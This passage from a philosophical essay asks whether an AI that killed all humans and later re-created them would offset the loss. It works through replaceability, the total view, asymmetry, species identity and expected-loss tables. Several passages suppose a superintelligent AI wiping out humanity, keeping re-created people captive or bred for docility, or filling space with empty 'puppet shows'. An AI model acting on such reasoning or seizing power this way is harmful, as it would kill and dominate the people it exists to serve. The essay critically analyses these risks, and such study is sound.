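- Some think humanity is valuable in itself, apart from how many happy lives it contains. For them, it matters whether the new people would continue the old humanity or start another.

Pro-extinctionists think a world without people is better than a world with them. Most still condemn mass killing and would like humanity to end by choosing not to have children. To them, an AI that killed everyone and then made new people would have done something terrible and then reversed its only good result. But some who want humanity to end because of how much people suffer or damage nature might accept new humans who lived painlessly and did no damage.

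The philosopher David Benatar would object to creating even very happy new humans, because he argues that being born is a net harm to anyone whose life contains any pain. He thinks avoiding pain is good even if nobody exists to benefit, but missing out on pleasure is bad only for someone who exists. Mogensen (2023) finds a flaw in this argument in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*. Benatar accepts that a life of mild pleasure and no pain is no worse than never existing. Suppose such a life has a well-being of 1 in each half. A life with 5 in the first half and −1 in the second seems better, since its total is 4 instead of 2, so it can't be worse than never existing either, even though it contains pain. To avoid this conclusion, Benatar would have to deny that it is ever worth accepting some pain for greater happiness at another time.

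### Can a new happy person make up for killing someone?

Philosophers call this the question of replaceability. In 1979 Peter Singer argued that it can be permissible to kill an animal painlessly if another with an equally good life takes its place, provided the animal isn't aware of itself as having a future. Singer denied that the argument applied to people who want to go on living, but some moral theories imply that it does.

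On the total view, one outcome is better than another if it contains more total well-being. If the average person has 40 good years left, killing 8.2 billion people destroys 328 billion years of good life. Creating 4.1 billion people who each live 80 equally good years would replace all those years, as long as these people would not have existed otherwise. *The Separateness of Persons Objection* quotes Singer's description of this way of thinking, in which beings are "receptacles of something valuable" and a broken one doesn't matter if another can hold the contents. In the National Humanities Center's *Taking Life* (2011), Singer warns against taking the metaphor too seriously, because pleasure can't exist without someone to feel it.

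The main objection to the total view is that it can justify killing everyone. Knutsson (2017) imagines a paradise with no suffering, where someone could kill all the inhabitants and replace them with beings whose total well-being would be very slightly greater. A utilitarian who accepts the total view has to say that this would be right. Each new life could even be only a hundredth as good as the lives replaced, as long as there were more than 100 times as many of them.

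Utilitarians often reply that in real life, killing is very unlikely to have the best results. This is a good reply when the killer is a fallible human, but it is less reassuring if the killer is a superintelligence that could predict the results well and make the replacements itself.

Singer tried to protect people from replacement by arguing that their desire to go on living counts for more than the happiness of someone new. On this account, creating a desire and then satisfying it does no good overall, just as you gain nothing by making yourself thirsty so that you can drink. McMahan (2025) argues in *Are animals – and persons – morally “replaceable”?* that this leads to a dilemma, because everyone has some desires that go unsatisfied. If happiness can never outweigh them, it is always wrong to have children. If happiness can outweigh them, the happiness of enough new people can also outweigh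 one person's desire to live.

Person-affecting views rule out replacement more directly. On the strictest version, an act is good or bad only if it makes things better or worse for people who exist, or will exist, regardless of what we do. Creating happy people doesn't benefit anyone in that group, so it can't make up for killing people. The main objection is that the same reasoning applies to miserable people. If an AI created a billion people whose lives were nothing but agony, then on this view creating them would not be wrong, apart from any effects on others.

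Many philosophers therefore prefer an asymmetry, on which creating miserable people is bad and creating happy people is neutral. But this weakens the protection against replacement. Mogensen gives an example with two people, Afryea and Beom-seok:

| Outcome | Afryea's well-being | Beom-seok's well-being |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | Never exists |
| B | 5 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 4 |

B only adds a life worth living to A, so B is not worse than A. C is better than B, because the same two people exist and their well-being is higher in total and equally shared. So C can't be worse than A, even though Afryea is worse off in C and the only other change, the added life, is supposed to be neutral. The philosopher John Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy", because it can swallow up both bad and good things. If an AI re-created people and also revived their music, the neutral value of the new lives might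 cancel the good of having the music back.

McMahan's own solution first gives the interests of people who exist more weight than the good of creating someone. Saving a 20-year-old who will live to 80 and creating someone who will live to 60 both provide 60 years of life, but it is hard to believe that we have equally strong reasons to do each. A large enough number of new people could still outweigh one death, so McMahan adds a moral constraint against killing people who have done nothing to make themselves liable to be killed. The constraint isn't absolute, but McMahan thinks it would never in practice permit replacing a person.

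This position seems the most plausible, because it lets us say that re-creation might be good without saying that it makes up for the killing. If a murderer later raises ten happy children, it is good that the children exist, but their existence does not make up for the murder.

Sandler makes a similar point about animals in *The Ethics of Reviving Long Extinct Species*. He says we can owe compensation only to someone we have harmed, and so rejects the argument some people make that we owe it to the passenger pigeon to bring it back because hunters wiped it out. A species has no mind or welfare of its own, and the birds that the hunters shot are dead. An AI that re-created humans would face the same problem, because the new people would not be the ones it had wronged.

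### Would it be the same humanity?

Many philosophers of biology regard a species as a historical thing, with a beginning, an end and an unbroken line of descent between them. One argument from this view is that once all the members of a species have died, nobody can make more. Finkelman and Siipi, in *The Extinction and De-Extinction of Species*, discuss several ways to classify revived animals. One is to call them replicas, which resemble the original species without belonging to it, so extinction remains final. Another is to call them members of a species that is still extinct, but this doesn't fit any of the species concepts in the paper.

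The usual reply is that revival is only slow, heavily assisted reproduction. A child conceived in a laboratory dish is plainly human. A child born from an embryo thawed after a thousand years should count as human too, because the process is the same but takes longer. A child made only from data is a harder case, since no living cell would connect the child to earlier humans. But the child's DNA would have its sequence because someone once had that sequence, so the child would still be descended from earlier humans through a recording of their DNA.

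Whether re-created humans would belong to our species may not matter much. In *Why wake the dead?*, Lean rejects three arguments that revived organisms ought to belong to the same species as the extinct ones. Someone who thought and felt as we do would matter just as much if they were classified as a different species.

The loss of living culture would be a more serious break. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, discusses an example from the philosopher Johann Frick, in which each generation of humans starts from scratch without knowing that earlier ones existed. Frick thinks much of what we mean by "humanity" would be lost in this case, even though the species survives. Finneron-Burns concludes that humanity consists of human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing. By that standard, a few thousand healthy children wouldn't be a restored humanity, though they might become one over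 time.

Re-created children would be better off than the generations in Frick's example if they had our books and recordings. Hebrew became an everyday spoken language again in the late 1800s, after many centuries of use mainly for prayer, study and writing, but the people who revived it already belonged to communities that read it. Without such a community, re-created children would learn everything from the AI, including what their ancestors were like and how they had died. If the AI left something out, no older person could tell them.

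*On the survival of humanity* (Frick, 2017) argues that we have reason to sustain humanity because it is valuable for its own sake. This resembles the conservative idea, which Mogensen discusses, that we should keep valuable things even if we could replace them with better ones. A museum that burned a painting by Fra Angelico would lose something even if it hung a better one in its place. Likewise, creating wiser and kinder humans would not make up for the loss of the old ones.

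Finneron-Burns compares humanity to a forest, which lasts only because new trees replace the old. That comparison fits better than the one to a painting. If a fire killed every tree and someone replanted the same ground from stored seed a thousand years later, people could reasonably disagree about whether the forest had returned. Mogensen also doubts that humanity deserves to be conserved in this way, given its cruelty and the many other species it has wiped out.

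### When re-creation would be worse than nothing

The new people might not be healthy or free. The AI would decide how many to create, where they lived and whether they could have children. It might keep them captive, as in the alien zoo that Yudkowsky and Soares imagine. It might also change them to make them easier to manage, as farmers have bred cattle to be docile.

Chickens show that the survival of a species can be a poor measure of how its members are doing. They far outnumber what their wild ancestors ever did, because people find them useful. Knutsson cites two experts who rated the lives of American farm animals on a scale from −10 to 10. They gave caged laying hens −8 and −7, but disagreed about chickens raised for meat, giving them 3 and −8. Singer argues that the replaceability argument, even if valid, can't justify factory farming, because the animals' lives seem to be more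 of a burden than a benefit to them.

An AI that bred humans for its own purposes could treat them the same way. Both the total view and the asymmetry imply that making people whose lives weren't worth living would be worse than leaving the planet empty. Extinction at least limits human suffering, and re-creation would remove that limit. Even an AI that meant well could cause harm. Daily Nous' *Philosophers On The Science & Ethics of Resurrecting Extinct Species* (2025) reports the worry that revived animals will suffer in the wild because nobody can prepare them for it. Humans raised by an AI and then set free might be no better prepared.

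The new beings might also have no experiences at all. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, on the website for their book, Soares tells a parable about an AI that fills galaxies with "puppet shows" of vaguely human-shaped figures. The shows satisfy drives the AI picked up in training, but nobody is there to enjoy them. An AI that wanted "humans" in some distorted sense might consider this a complete success.

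### How much should a chance of re-creation reassure us?

Suppose there is a 10% chance that an AI would re-create humanity after killing everyone. This would follow from a 50% chance of the AI lasting long enough, a 50% chance of it then learning how, and a 40% chance of it then choosing to do it. Suppose too that the new humanity would restore half the value of the future we had lost.

Let the deaths of everyone alive count as a loss of 1, and let the lost future count as 99. These numbers are only for illustration, and many further-loss theorists would give the future much more weight. On the total view, the expected loss from extinction is

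1 + 99 × (1 − 0.10 × 0.50) ≈ 95,

compared with 100 if re-creation were impossible. On an equivalence view, the lost future doesn't count, so the loss is 1 either way. The table shows how the results change with other assumptions.

| Chance of re-creation | Share of the lost future restored | Expected loss, equivalence view | Expected loss, total view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 1 | 100 |
| 10% | 50% | 1 | 95 |
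| 10% | 100% | 1 | 90 |
| 50% | 50% | 1 | 75 |
| 100% | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 100% | 101% | 1 | About 0 |
| 10% | −50% (miserable lives) | 1, plus the new suffering | 105 |

On the total view, if re-creation were certain, a new future just over 1% better than the lost one would make up for all 8.2 billion deaths, while on an equivalence view no future could make up for them.

If re-creation had a 10% chance of restoring half the lost value, someone who accepts the total view should be about 5% less concerned about extinction, while someone who accepts an equivalence view should be no less concerned. The 5% figure assumes that the new lives would be good. If re-creation were just as likely to produce equally bad lives, it would provide no reassurance on average.

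People could easily lose this small benefit by becoming careless. If the risk of extinction were 10% and the hope of re-creation led people to let that risk rise above about 10.5%, the expected loss would be greater than if they had never heard of re-creation. Sandler likewise worries that the conservation of endangered animals would suffer if people came to believe they could let a species die out as long as they had saved its DNA.

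Sandler also cautions against assuming that reviving species must take resources away from protecting them, and the same caution applies to storing human genomes. Keeping a quartz disc in a salt cave diverts very little money or effort from preventing extinction, so on the total view the disc is worth having, provided that nobody treats it as a reason to accept more risk.
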